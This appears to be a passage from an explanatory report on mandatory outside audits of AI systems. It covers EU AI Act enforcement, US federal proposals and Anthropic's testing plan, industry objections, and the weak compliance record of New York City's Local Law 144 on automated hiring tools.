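After release, the Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including those with the fewest safeguards. Developers must not retaliate against researchers who test in good faith. The first of the two exceptions also applies here.

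Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts, which began work in 2026, can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. These powers are stronger than those of any US state, because the AI Office can evaluate a model even if its developer declines to hire an evaluator.

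The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants. If the bank were in Frankfurt, its refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI system that scored loan applicants would. The supplier of the loan system could assess it against the Act's requirements and declare that it complied, without an outside check. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessment, unless the supplier has followed approved European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through whatever assessment the product already needs, which often involves an outside body.

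Suppliers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. The bank would have to watch how the system performed and tell the supplier about any risks it noticed. These duties could partly solve the problem in the double-refund case, where the developer might never have heard about the fault, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

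These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Federal proposals and Amodei's plan

The United States has no federal law that requires outside checks of frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. Under the draft, as the California Assembly committee describes it, a federal centre would license auditors and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give the auditor prompt access to staff and unredacted records.

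The auditor would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. That would close the main gap in the Illinois law. The centre could pass serious findings to the Attorney General. But the developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms, so it could look for a lenient one.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also enters the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws (preemption). If a federal law displaced the Illinois audit before federal audits began, developers could face neither audit. The Illinois Senate's version of the state's act would let developers comply by following a federal law instead, provided that law requires audits at least as strict.

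Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to go further. In June he called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and said the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. Two years earlier, Anthropic had argued it was too soon to know what standards to set.

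In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also proposed having evaluators work inside the laboratories and giving the government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These additions would extend the check to models that a company still uses only internally, like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An on-site evaluator could warn of danger early, and a power to block training would make the warning harder to ignore. The plan would also require the government to judge how dangerous a model might become before it is fully trained, which is much harder than judging a finished model.

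### Objections to mandates

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, argues that governments should not require outside audits until there are agreed standards for them, and would rather companies assessed their own systems. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations made a similar case in a letter about AB 1405. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors need recognised qualifications, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct.

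The complaint about standards is fair, and Brown, who runs an audit firm, also thinks AI has too few criteria to audit against. But this is a better argument for preparing than for delaying indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois allows about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits. California is setting qualifications first, much as the trade associations wanted. Yet the Chamber also opposed an earlier version of SB 813, saying that the proposed seven-member commission could not possibly know enough about every industry that uses AI. Legislators then dropped the commission and gave the work to a state agency advised by working groups.

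OpenAI objects that different rules in each state cause confusion without improving safety. It supported the Illinois law and wants other states to copy it. TechNet, another trade group, warns that Ohio and Connecticut are developing their own versions of California's scheme. Differing rules are a real burden, though legislators can reduce it by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

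OpenAI also says the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. The amendment doesn't support this claim very well, because it ties reviews to the calendar and to the developer's risk reports, and doesn't require developers to wait for a review before releasing a model. The reviews would still take up staff time, which could cause some delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford.

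Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences these rules. In June it published a framework under which evaluators would assess the adequacy of a developer's risk report, its analytical rigour, and the "appropriateness and materiality" of its redactions, and say whether they disagreed with its key claims. The Massachusetts amendment lists the same four items in the same order, with much of the same wording. Its plan for developing a market of evaluators also follows Anthropic's closely.

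Influence over the text doesn't show that Anthropic would profit from it. Anthropic would face the same reviews as its competitors, and the Illinois threshold of $500 million would exempt most start-ups. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the other large developers oppose the Massachusetts proposal, which would be surprising if it mainly protected large developers. Sacks's objection is stronger against a power to block training, because officials would then decide which companies could build the next model. Three reviews a year would also be harder to manage for a company just above the threshold than for Anthropic, which already works with outside evaluators. The best protection is probably for legislators to publish who drafted each provision and to stop developers, including Anthropic, from choosing their evaluators.

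### New York City's law on hiring tools

None of the mandates for frontier AI has been in effect long enough to judge. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides a longer record for ordinary AI systems.

The law covers automated tools that score or rank people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

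The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with this law but may have violated other laws.

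In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites, as a job applicant might, for the disclosures the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't tell these employers apart from ones that ignored the law, which is why the researchers chose the term "null compliance". Some students may also have missed hard-to-find documents, although an applicant would probably have missed them too.

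The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city department in charge of enforcement. Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI compliance company, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in an audit of 2 December 2025 and found that the city's 311 helpline had misrouted 75% of calls about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases when they reviewed the same companies.

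The Comptroller's review is especially useful because it rechecked the department's work, like a back-check in Gujarat. The 17 cases were only potential violations, but even if half of them were not violations, the department would have missed most of the rest.

### Why so few audits appeared

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision. An employer whose recruiters consider each score alongside a CV and an interview can argue that the score is one of several factors, and nobody outside the company can easily check. The Illinois law avoids much of this problem because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are easier to measure than a score's influence on a recruiter.

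The city also has no list of the employers that use these tools, so when an employer has no audit, inspectors can't tell whether it needed one. New York State's register of large frontier developers is a better starting point, because the state will know which developers should have a safety framework. A register of hiring tools would be longer, but the city could ask vendors for lists of their customers.

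Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that the employer used one, particularly if the employer broke the rule about telling them. The department received only two complaints in about two years. According to Braidwood, it has since promised to be more proactive.

An employer with a biased tool might reasonably conclude that it is cheaper not to publish an audit. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately, so 100 days with an unaudited tool could cost $149,000. But if the chance of getting caught were 1%, the expected cost would be only $1,490. An audit would probably cost more than that, and a published ratio of 0.6 could also attract a discrimination lawsuit.

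Raising fines would therefore help less than catching more offenders. If inspections caught half of them, the expected cost of those 100 days would rise to about $74,500 with no change to the fines.

The audits also had limits. An employer using a tool for the first time could rely on figures from other employers, whose applicants might be quite different. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem with Epic's figures. And because the law has no pass mark, even an accurate audit that finds serious bias doesn't oblige the employer to fix the tool.

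Nobody has shown whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer. Showing this would require data on who got jobs before and after the law, preferably with a comparison city, but studies so far have counted documents instead. Frontier AI laws could leave the same gap. If Illinois publishes every audit on time in 2028, it will have done better than New York City at getting audits done, but it will still need to measure whether developers changed their models or safeguards because of the auditors' findings.
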